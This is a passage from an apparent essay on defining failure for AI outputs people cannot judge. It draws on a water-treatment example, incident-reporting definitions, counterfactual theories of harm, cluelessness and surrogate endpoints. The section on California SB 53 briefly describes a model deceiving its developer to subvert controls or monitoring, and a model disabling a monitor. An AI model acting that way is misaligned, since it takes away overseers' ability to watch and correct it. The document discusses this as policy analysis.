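If the council had known for certain that the chance of a bad year was 10%, it would have learned nothing about the plan from the bad year. The experiments were deliberately set up this way, with all the odds stated. The odds are usually uncertain for unjudgeable outputs, so an evaluator who thinks less of them after a bad result is often reasoning correctly, though it would be a mistake to treat 86% as 100%.

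### A proof too long to read

The criterion also implies that an output fails only if it has a bad result. An invalid proof that nobody uses has no effect on the world, so by this criterion it has not failed. But it has surely failed as a proof, because it does not establish its conclusion.

Mathematicians can no longer read every proof, which is a problem for a defender who replies that the criterion covers only outputs nobody can judge, and that mathematicians judge proofs by reading them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines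 of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need about 16 years to read it. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Whether this proof is unjudgeable depends on whether a proof checker is an ordinary tool. If it is, people can judge the proof and the outcome criterion does not apply. If it isn't, the criterion applies, but consequences are the wrong measure of the proof's success. If the proof led mathematicians to abandon a more fruitful line of research, the world might be worse off, but the hypothesis would still be proved. The best response is to narrow the criterion to unjudgeable outputs whose purpose is to bring something about. The argument from the judge's ceiling applied only to such outputs anyway.

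Computers can also check proofs about practical outputs, such as a proof that the water plan never exceeds the legal dose of disinfectant. That proof would settle the question of dose without anyone drinking the water. People could still fall ill, because the proof covers only what its assumptions describe, and they may leave out a chemical reaction in the old pipes.

### Flaws that nothing triggers

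Engineers have a more exact vocabulary for design flaws. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one.

The water plan might include a rule that doubles the disinfectant dose whenever the river falls below 1°C. If the river has never been that cold, the rule is a dormant fault. When the river does get that cold one winter, the control software sets the dose to twice the proper amount, which is an error. If a separate limiter on the pump blocks the overdose, residents get normal water and there is no failure. Without the limiter, the overdose enters the water supply and the service fails. Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues mention built-in safeguards, unplanned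 redundancy, and faulty values that the system overwrites or never needs.

In these terms, an output can be defective and harm nobody because it contains a fault that has not led to a failure. Whether this defends the outcome criterion depends on which system is meant, because on the same account a component's failure becomes a fault in the larger system around it. If the AI system's job is to deliver a sound plan, it fails when it delivers this one, but for the waterworks that failure is a dormant fault, and the service continues as before. Under the outcome criterion, the system is the whole world, so a plan that a software engineer would send back at once does not count as a failure.

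The expected-outcome version counts dormant faults in proportion to their risk. Suppose the river has a 2% chance each year of getting cold enough to cause an overdose, which would make 1,000 people ill. The rule then adds 20 expected cases a year. If the plan otherwise prevents 50 cases a year, it still produces 30 fewer than the old treatment and passes, even though it has a flaw that any engineer would want to remove. It would fail if it were compared with the same plan without the rule.

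### Reckless plans that work

A different plan has a 60% chance of preventing 50 cases a year and a 40% chance of causing 200. On average it adds 50 cases a year, so it fails on the expected-outcome version. If the city adopts it and it works, it is a success on the actual-outcome version, just as good as a plan that prevented 50 cases without any risk.

Experienced professionals make similar judgements. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, which they define as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They had students and NASA employees and contractors rate a project manager whose decisions ended in mission success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

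In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Surviving a risk can be a good reason to think it is smaller than one had feared, so Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were simply learning from the near miss. They concluded that the participants felt safer but had not necessarily come to think failure was less likely. If so, the near miss led them to take more risk without giving them a good reason to do so.

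Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, argue that some kinds of near miss make people complacent while others move them to act. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed a project's importance and put more weight on safety relative to goals such as efficiency. Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, says people usually overlook near misses because they tend to "over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened".

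The actual-outcome version has the same weakness, and it matters most when the bad result is rare and very large. Take a plan with a 99% chance of preventing 50 cases and a 1% chance of causing an outbreak of 10,000. On average it causes about 50 more cases than it prevents. If 20 cities adopted such plans independently, there would be an 82% chance that none of them had an outbreak in the first year. In that case, all 20 plans would count as successes, and the record would seem to support adopting more of them. A few years of results would reveal the risk of the 60–40 plan, but probably not the risk of this one.

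### Where institutions draw the line

Organisations that collect reports of AI accidents have to decide whether to include events that harmed nobody. Under the OECD's definitions, such events can be AI hazards, which "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident, but not incidents themselves. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which proposed these definitions, classes near misses as hazards. So a reckless water plan that happened to work would be a hazard, while a good plan that caused an outbreak through bad luck would be an incident.

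The OECD also counts violations of rights as harm. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright before the model is in wide use. Under the outcome criterion, such a breach would matter only if rights counted in measuring how good a world is.

The OECD's reporting framework for governments, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), covers hazards as well as incidents. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses news reports of both. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies "incident" to near misses as well as harmful events, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

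The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts an event as a "serious incident" only if it has an actual result. Article 3 defines the term as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's 2021 draft also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to the listed harms, but legislators left those words out of the final Act.

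California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", and lists four kinds. Three of them involve actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

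The fourth does not. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

| Term | Harmful events | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | Yes | No |
| OECD: AI hazard | No | Yes |
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*: incident | Yes | Yes |
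| EU AI Act: serious incident | Only the listed results | No |
| California SB 53: critical safety incident | Only the listed kinds | Only certain deception by a model |

A category for hazards corrects for luck only if someone can recognise a hazard. Engineers who can't judge a water plan, and who have just watched it prevent 50 cases, have no reason to report that it had a 40% chance of causing 200 cases. SB 53's provision on deception partly avoids this problem, because it concerns the model's conduct towards its developer. A developer might catch a model disabling a monitor without understanding the plan the model was working on.

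## Worse than what alternative?

Whether a water plan prevented 50 cases of illness depends on how many there would have been without it. Suppose the city had 500 cases last year, adopted the AI system's plan, and had 450 this year. Suppose also that a farm upstream stopped letting manure run into the river, which alone would have cut cases to 400 under the old treatment. The plan was a success compared with last year but a failure compared with what would have happened without it, and the numbers in both comparisons are correct.

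### Four baselines

Four baselines come up often, and the verdict on a plan can depend on which one is used. Suppose that if the city had hired a human consultant instead, the consultant's recommendation would have led to 470 cases, and that the best plan available to the AI system would have led to 300.

| Baseline | Cases this year | Verdict on a plan with 450 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier state (last year's total) | 500 | Success |
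| Inaction (keeping the old treatment) | 400 | Failure |
| What a human would have done | 470 | Success |
| The best available option | 300 | Failure |

The earlier state is a popular baseline because it is the only one people can look up. But comparing against it attributes to the plan everything else that changed during the year. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) criticises a definition of this type, on which people suffer harm when they lose some of a good they had. If an AI assistant manages someone's savings, that definition doesn't distinguish money the assistant lost from money that would have been lost in a market fall anyway.

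Inaction removes the effect of the farm, but it isn't always a neutral alternative. Someone who doesn't give a friend a set of golf clubs does the friend no harm, but a shop clerk who doesn't hand over clubs a customer has paid for does harm the customer. In the clerk's case, the natural baseline is handing over the clubs.

The human baseline suits tools that advise professionals. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses it to define harm, which occurs when an expert would have got a case right alone but gets it wrong with the system's help. People with different interests can still dispute this baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical brain-scan system that is more accurate than doctors overall but misses an operable tumour, and the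 patient dies. The family compares this with the diagnosis a doctor would probably have made. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other results that could have occurred under that policy.

The strictest baseline is the outcome of the best available option. By this standard, a plan that led to 301 cases would fail if another available plan would have led to 300. People who can't judge a system's outputs also don't know which one was best. But only this baseline counts it as a failure when a system that could have produced an excellent plan produces a mediocre one.

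Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking choose the baseline. They compare this to asking whether a treatment is effective, which has no answer until someone names the alternative. Leaving the choice open seems right, as long as people choose before the results arrive. Afterwards, the plan's sponsors can pick a baseline of 500 cases and its critics can pick 300. The choice matters less than the table suggests when the aim is to rank outputs rather than to pass or fail them. A plan with 430 cases has 20 fewer than one with 450, whichever baseline is used.

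### Harm to one person

The outcome criterion compares whole worlds. Philosophers have a similar definition for individuals, the counterfactual comparative account of harm: an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues call it the most widely accepted definition and turn it into a formula. They replace "had the agent not performed it" with a default action ā, which can be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. If an agent took action a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm is

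h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

The sum runs over the outcomes y* that might have followed the default action. P is the probability of each outcome, given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. The "max" keeps only the cases where she would have done better under the default. A matching formula for benefit keeps those where she would have done worse.

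Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. For every 100 patients, with no treatment as the default, the numbers are:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved, of the 50 who would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Killed, of the 50 who would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
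| Alive at the end | 80 | 80 |

The second column assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill either kind of patient. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the difference between 80% survival with either treatment and 50% without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm.

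A criterion that counts survivors therefore rates the two treatments as equal, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors consistently prefer treatment 1. To capture that preference, the researchers subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. At λ = 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but treatment 2 drops to 0.7. In a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, they found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the improvement in symptoms by 2% and the expected harm by 90%.

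Whether to build this into the definition of failure is a question about V, the measure of how good a world is. A council might well think it worse to make a healthy person ill than to fail to protect someone who would have been ill anyway. But measures that count who is harmed can behave oddly when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with an invented example of three ways to deal with latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

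| Treatment | Results, with rank in brackets |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Between a half and two thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and between a half and two thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if it had never treated them.

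Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which always gives a consistent order, though that order depends on the utilities. If the ranks themselves serve as utilities, all three options average 3.5. One alternative scale puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses that order. Their example counts how many patients are worse off but not by how much, so it applies most directly to rules that minimise the number of people harmed. Richens and colleagues' formula does account for the size of each loss. The example is still a good reason to keep the outcome criterion in terms of averages or totals, and to include any special concern about causing harm explicitly in V.

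### When something else would have done the damage

Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a rebel base. The real rebels were nearby and about to kill all the refugees. Because the refugees would have died anyway, the counterfactual comparative account implies that the drone did not harm them, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced.

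Beckers and colleagues' account has two main conditions. The person must end up below a default utility, the level she could reasonably expect. And the action, rather than some alternative, must have caused that result rather than a better one. Their test for causation can hold some facts as they actually were while changing the action. The rebels killed nobody, because the refugees were already dead. If that fact is held fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. Because of the default utility, the account doesn't count every failure to benefit someone as harm. A waiter who gets no tip falls below the default in the United States, where tips are expected, but not in much of Europe.

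The verdict can also depend on which alternatives were available. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer says the only other possibility was a much worse crash. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. On Beckers and colleagues' account, the car harmed Bob whoever is right, since he ended up worse off than the default of being uninjured. But they also define "strict harm", which requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. The car strictly harmed Bob only if alerting him was a real option.

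The two formal accounts give different figures even for the simple treatments. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with Richens and colleagues' 0% and 10%. The figures differ partly because Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once. The 16% matches the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, multiplied by the 80% chance that treatment 2 would have cured them. The 20% harmed by treatment 2 are all the patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway.

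Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption differently, by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. For the drone, that would mean counting the bombs' direct effect but not their effect on the rebels' plans. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeler too much freedom in choosing the paths. Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so by Beckers and colleagues' test the officer harmed him, even though he would have died whatever the officer did.

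Neither side has a definition that fits every intuition. The outcome criterion can avoid much of the dispute, since it concerns whether an output made the world worse, not who is to blame. But pre-emption exposes a gap in it. Two companies might sell water plans that would each cause 700 cases, and the city would have bought either one if the other had not been for sale. If the baseline is whatever would otherwise have happened, neither plan is a failure. The simplest remedy is to compare each plan with something other than its rival, such as the old treatment. Both plans would then count as failures, and the city wouldn't need a theory of causation.

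### Baselines that nobody has measured

Often a baseline is missing only because nobody collected the data. The standard remedy is to randomise, as Penda Health's clinics did. Some people receive the output and others do not, and the second group's results are used to estimate what would have happened to the first group without it. This gives an average for each group, but it does not show what would have happened to any one person, so it does not establish how many people an output harmed.

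Take a trial in which 80% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated ones do. Every patient belongs to one of four types, with unknown shares:

- *p*: recovers either way;
- *q*: recovers only with treatment;
- *r*: recovers only without treatment, and so is harmed by it;
- *s*: recovers in neither case.

The treated group gives p + q = 0.8, and the untreated group gives p + r = 0.5. The four shares add up to 1, so r + s = 0.2, and r, the share of patients harmed, cannot be more than 0.2. It could be 0, with p = 0.5, q = 0.3 and s = 0.2, or 0.2, with p = 0.3, q = 0.5 and s = 0. Both sets of shares fit the trial exactly, so the treatment may harm nobody or as many as one patient in five. Richens and colleagues' two treatments would produce identical trial results, though by their measure one harms nobody and the other harms a tenth of patients.

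Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that more data of the same kind would not help: outside a few special cases, even an infinitely large trial leaves a range. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the recovery rates with and without treatment, the share harmed lies between

max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) and min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).

Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are young, with recovery rates of 90% untreated and 80% treated, and half are old, with rates of 10% and 80%. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%. But the treatment harms between 10% and 20% of the young and between 0% and 10% of the old, so it harms between 5% and 15% of all patients. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that splitting patients into two well-chosen groups is always enough to reach the best possible lower bound, or the best possible upper bound.

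The possible number of people harmed can range enormously when bad outcomes are rare. If a water plan cut cases from 500 to 450, it might have protected 50 people and hurt nobody. Or it might have protected all 500 and made 450 others ill. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same concern into a method for training systems that make a series of decisions. For an action that is better on average, it defines the harm rate as the share of people who would have done better under the alternative. It notes that this share can be large if effects vary a lot from person to person.

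Researchers can learn more by making assumptions. The systems that Straitouri and colleagues study give an expert a short list of answers and require the expert to choose from it. If leaving wrong answers off the list never causes an expert to miss a right answer that is still on it, then the system does harm only when it leaves out a right answer that the expert would have chosen alone. Researchers can estimate how often that happens from experts' unaided answers, before anybody uses the system. No experiment can verify the assumption, however, because it concerns what the same expert would do in two situations at once. A weaker version, about success rates rather than individual experts, can be tested but gives only a range for how often the system does harm.

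None of this defeats the outcome criterion. If V is the total number of cases, only averages matter, and randomisation supplies them. Sawant and Stensrud argue for comparing average utilities on the same grounds. The problem of individual harm arises only for people who want V to treat causing an illness as worse than failing to prevent one. They can measure a plan's total effect, but usually not the quantity they care about.

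### Baselines that nobody can measure

Randomisation requires units that can be treated separately, and a city with a single water network can't give the new treatment to only some households. If districts had separate supplies, the city could compare them, but illness also spreads from person to person. A bad plan in one district would therefore raise the number of cases in the next, and the comparison would understate its harm. Kallus's results assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

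Some outputs occur only once. If a government follows an AI system's advice on how to respond to a new epidemic, no one can observe what would have happened if it had done something else. Analysts can compare the country with similar ones or simulate the epidemic, but their conclusion then depends on how similar the countries are or how accurate the simulation is.

The same problem arises when everyone receives the treatment, because Kallus also assumes that people of every kind have some chance of going without it. Once every clinic in a country uses the same diagnostic model, no patients are left to compare against. Researchers could compare outcomes with those from before the model arrived, but that is the earlier-state baseline again, and they would credit the model with the effects of every new drug since. If clinicians have lost skills they no longer practise, switching the model off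 in a few clinics would measure how they cope without a tool they rely on, not how they would have worked had it never existed. The only reliable protection is to keep a comparison group from the start. Penda did this for a few months, but a developer whose model reaches hundreds of millions of people in a week may never have the chance.

In these cases there may still be a true answer that nobody can find out. The outcome criterion, read literally, is unaffected because it requires only that the world be worse than the baseline, but people can't apply it with any confidence.

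### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks the question of what would have happened otherwise often has no answer. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) criticizes consequentialism as philosophers usually state it, but his argument applies equally to any standard that compares what happened with what would have happened.

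It begins with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and going to the pub. If you help her, going to the pub has no consequences, because you didn't do it. To compare the two, you have to ask what would have happened if you had gone.

Suppose first that the world contains real chance. If you had gone to the pub and somebody had then tossed a coin, Hájek says it is false that the coin would have landed heads, because it might have landed tails, and the same reasoning applies to tails. There is also no particular ticket that would have won the next lottery. Much of history depends on similar chances. A moment's delay changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and therefore who is born, whom they meet and what they do. So there is no truth about how good the whole future would have been. Some philosophers regard such claims as neither true nor false, but they agree with Hájek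 that the claims are not true.

Suppose instead that the laws of nature fix everything that follows from a given starting point. "If you had gone to the pub" still doesn't describe a starting point. You might have arrived 17 milliseconds past a certain second, or 18, and one arrival might have led to a century of saints and the other to a century of tyrants. Specifying the exact millisecond doesn't solve the problem. You can't control your arrival that precisely, so it isn't an option you could have chosen. Hájek calls this clumsiness, as distinct from cluelessness, which is not knowing what the effects would be. Your arrival is also only a tiny part of the state of the world, all of which helps determine what comes next.

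Some philosophers reply that there is a fact about what would have happened, just as there is a fact today about how tomorrow's coin toss will land, even though nobody knows it yet. Hájek answers that a prediction comes true or false when the coin lands, but nothing ever settles how an untossed coin would have landed. The philosophers' reply therefore requires believing in special facts about things that never happened, with a complete history for every possible "if".

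In the water plan example, supposing that the city had kept the old treatment does not settle who would have drunk which glass of water, or when. If the old treatment gives 500 cases a year on average and people fall ill independently, the number would be between about 456 and 544 in 95 years out of 100. A plan that led to 300 cases did better than the old treatment would have done in almost any version of that year. If the plan led to 490 cases, there may be no fact for an investigation to find about whether it did better or worse than the old treatment would have done.

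### Three ways out

Hájek considers three repairs. One is to count only short-term consequences, described in general terms. For example, if you had gone to the pub, you would have had fun for an hour or two, regardless of the exact millisecond you went. Such claims are common sense, although Hájek doubts even these. This repair works for the plan with 300 cases, but it fails when the short-term result is a matter of chance. Hájek imagines a psychopath who could connect a doomsday device to a fair coin. If he did, billions of people might die or might not, so it isn't true that they would, and a standard based only on what would happen can't account for how terrible the act would be. Similarly, if the council rejects a water plan with an even chance of causing an outbreak, it isn't true that the plan would have caused one.

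Another repair uses objective chances in place of what would have happened. There is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, but its chance of landing heads was a half, no matter who might have tossed it or when. Chances are also far less sensitive to small details than results are. In Hájek's example, balls drop through a board studded with pegs. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but moving the release point to the left shifts the whole pile to the left. We can know that an action shifts the average in this way without knowing the average itself.

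Hájek's remaining suggestion is to use degrees of belief. This avoids the metaphysics almost entirely, but it requires choosing whose beliefs to use. Hájek rejects using whatever beliefs people happen to hold, even if their probabilities are consistent, because morality can't rest on that. The beliefs that the evidence supports would be better, but they may be too vague to determine which of two options has the higher expected value. That is likely with outputs nobody can judge, because people have little evidence about them. Using the AI system's own beliefs would bring a further problem, because observers cannot in general work out from a system's behaviour how much harm it expects its decisions to do compared with a baseline. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, and show that observers can only put bounds on the amount.

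Of the three, objective chance gives the most usable definition of failure, which is the expected-outcome version with chances in place of anyone's information. This definition also fits the way people measure baselines, because the two averages in a randomised trial estimate the chance-weighted averages that the definition compares. But it requires that all the events that matter have chances, which Hájek assumes and others dispute. Short-term consequences are enough when the margin is wide, and a council has to act on beliefs before any results come in, but neither works as a general definition.

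The actual-outcome version, as originally stated, does not survive Hájek's argument, because one side of its comparison is a single world that never existed. A weaker form of it does. One can compare what really happened with the average of what could have happened under the baseline:

V_T(actual world with y) < E[V_T(world with baseline b)].

If 700 people fall ill under the plan and the old treatment would have led to 500 illnesses on average, the plan has failed. This judgment doesn't require knowing exactly how many people would have fallen ill without the plan. Hájek mentions a worry about mixing standards in this way, because the chosen action is judged by its results and the alternatives by a different standard. Bad luck can still affect the plan's result but not the baseline, which is an average, though this matters little over a long series of independent outputs.

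## What if the harm comes late or is spread thinly?

Even after a council has settled on a baseline, it has to decide how long to wait. Suppose the water plan prevents 50 cases of illness a year at first, but the varying dose of disinfectant slowly corrodes the city's pipes, and from the eleventh year on the plan causes 80 extra cases a year. The verdict then depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Net cases prevented | Verdict |
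|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | Success |
| 10 years | 500 | Success |
| 16 years | 20 | Success |
| 17 years | −60 | Failure |
| 30 years | −1,100 | Failure |

A council that reviewed the plan after ten years would find 500 fewer cases and would probably recommend it to other cities.

Discounting can change the verdict again. If each year's cases count 10% less than the previous year's, a case in year 11 has about a third of the weight of one in year 1, and the plan remains a success over any horizon. With a 5% discount, it becomes a failure in year 21. Developers may choose a discount because it makes training work better, but that doesn't justify treating people who fall ill in year 11 as less important.

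### How often verdicts reverse

The best records of such reversals come from online platforms, whose engineers run thousands of randomised experiments a year and leave a few running for a long time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities had learned from these experiments. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality signals, including one for clickbait, from the formula that ranked posts. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

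Most of the experts nevertheless thought that reversals were rare. Researchers at Netflix found that in 95% of 200 experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. That is reassuring about small changes to a familiar product, but two months is not long. Teams also tend to stop experiments with very large effects, good or bad, so the ones that run for years are not typical. The outcomes were mostly measures of use and revenue, which can rise while users become worse off.

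The reversals the experts did report often involved things that appealed to people at first but disappointed them later, such as clickbait or games that charged players aggressively. AI help can follow the same pattern. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After only 10 to 15 minutes with AI assistance, people persisted less and performed worse when they had to work alone. An evaluator who looked only at the answers they produced with help would have missed this effect.

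Some effects take longer to appear. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, but some changes in their psychological needs showed up only in a follow-up survey two weeks later.

### Cluelessness

Consequences don't stop after 30 years, or 300. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is a serious problem for consequentialism, because people have almost no idea what the total consequences of their acts will be. In an example based on one of Lenman's, a doctor saves a pregnant woman many centuries ago, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Hájek objected that there is often no fact about what would have happened otherwise. Lenman's objection holds even if there is such a fact, because nobody could find it out.

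Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, rejects two replies to the objection. The first is that an act's effects die away over time. But small delays change who is born, as in Hájek's argument, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. The second is that unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out. Some do, but if an act has n independent later effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the typical size of their sum grows in proportion to √n. With 10,000 such effects, that size is about 80, and an act that starts with a benefit of 1 has about a 50.4% chance of doing good overall.

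Under the actual-outcome version with an unlimited horizon, the water plan therefore has a roughly even chance of being a failure, even if it spares thousands of people in its first decade. Replacing the baseline with an average doesn't help, because the distant future under the plan can still turn out better or worse than that average.

Greaves defends expected value against this objection. Take some remote event, such as the rise of a dictator in the next century. Adopting the plan might lead to it, but so might keeping the old treatment, through a chain of accidents that is exactly as plausible. If the probability is p in both cases and the event has value v, it contributes

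pv − pv = 0

to the comparison. The only effects that remain are those that people have some reason to connect with one option rather than the other.

Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which says that people should give possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf and that its cover has a single colour. The probability that it is red would be 1/2, because the book is either red or not red, but also 1/n, because red is one of n colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. People rightly give heads a probability of 1/2 when they know nothing about a coin, and doctors could learn little from medical trials without some similar assumption. Nobody has worked out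 exactly where the principle applies, but Greaves thinks it clearly does in the case of the dictator, where every story about one option has an exact counterpart about the other.

Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, people have some reasons to think that one option's indirect effects will be systematically better, other reasons to think they will be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Evaluators rank it highly because it prevents the deaths of young children. But preventing those deaths also affects the size of the population for generations, and this effect might matter more than the direct benefit. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, and no plausible principle requires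 people to treat two conclusions as equally probable just because the arguments for them are inconclusive.

The water plan could raise the same difficulty. Engineers who rely on an AI system for plans might lose the skill to run the waterworks without it, or they might gain time to replace old pipes. Suppose the plan directly prevents 50 cases, while reasonable estimates of these indirect effects range from 150 cases prevented to 150 caused. The expected total then ranges from 200 prevented to 100 caused. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a set of probabilities rather than a single one. The most promising account Greaves finds on that view is that it can be indeterminate which options are permissible. By the same reasoning, the expected-outcome version would not classify the water plan as either a success or a failure.

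Some consequentialists reply that effects nobody can weigh shouldn't override effects people can weigh, so the 50 cases decide the matter. Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is, because choosing a job or a degree raises the same problem, and most people manage that without despair. But *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

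When people can't tell what an AI system's output will lead to, the argument from symmetry works best for accidental effects. If the system picked one plan out of thousands because of effects that people can't see, those effects are not accidents, and there is no reason to assume that another plan would have been equally likely to produce them. Whether they are good depends on what training has led the system to pursue, and people may have mixed evidence about that.

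A fixed time horizon avoids much of the trouble. The council can decide in advance to count illness over 30 years and ignore more remote effects, such as the rise of a dictator in the next century. This makes the criterion usable, but it leaves out real harm that occurs after year 30.

### A heart drug that passed the early test

A council will not wait 30 years before deciding whether to keep a plan, so it will look for a proxy, such as the amount of corrosion in a sample of pipes after six months.

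The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known medical example of how this can go wrong. It tested whether suppressing irregular beats that start in the heart's lower chambers would prevent sudden death in people who had survived a heart attack. The trial admitted only patients whose irregular beats could be suppressed by one of its drugs, then randomly gave each patient either a drug or a placebo. So by the early measure, the drugs worked in everyone who took part.

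NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs therefore increased the kind of death doctors hoped they would prevent. Non-lethal problems were about equally common in both groups, so watching for milder side effects would not have given a warning. The investigators stopped giving patients either drug, but they did not know why the drugs were killing people.

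An early measure can also show a benefit that doesn't last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots designed to build a relationship with the user improved people's mood at first, but the improvement shrank from session to session. The researchers found no effect on emotional health over a month (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear effect on social health.

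### The surrogate index

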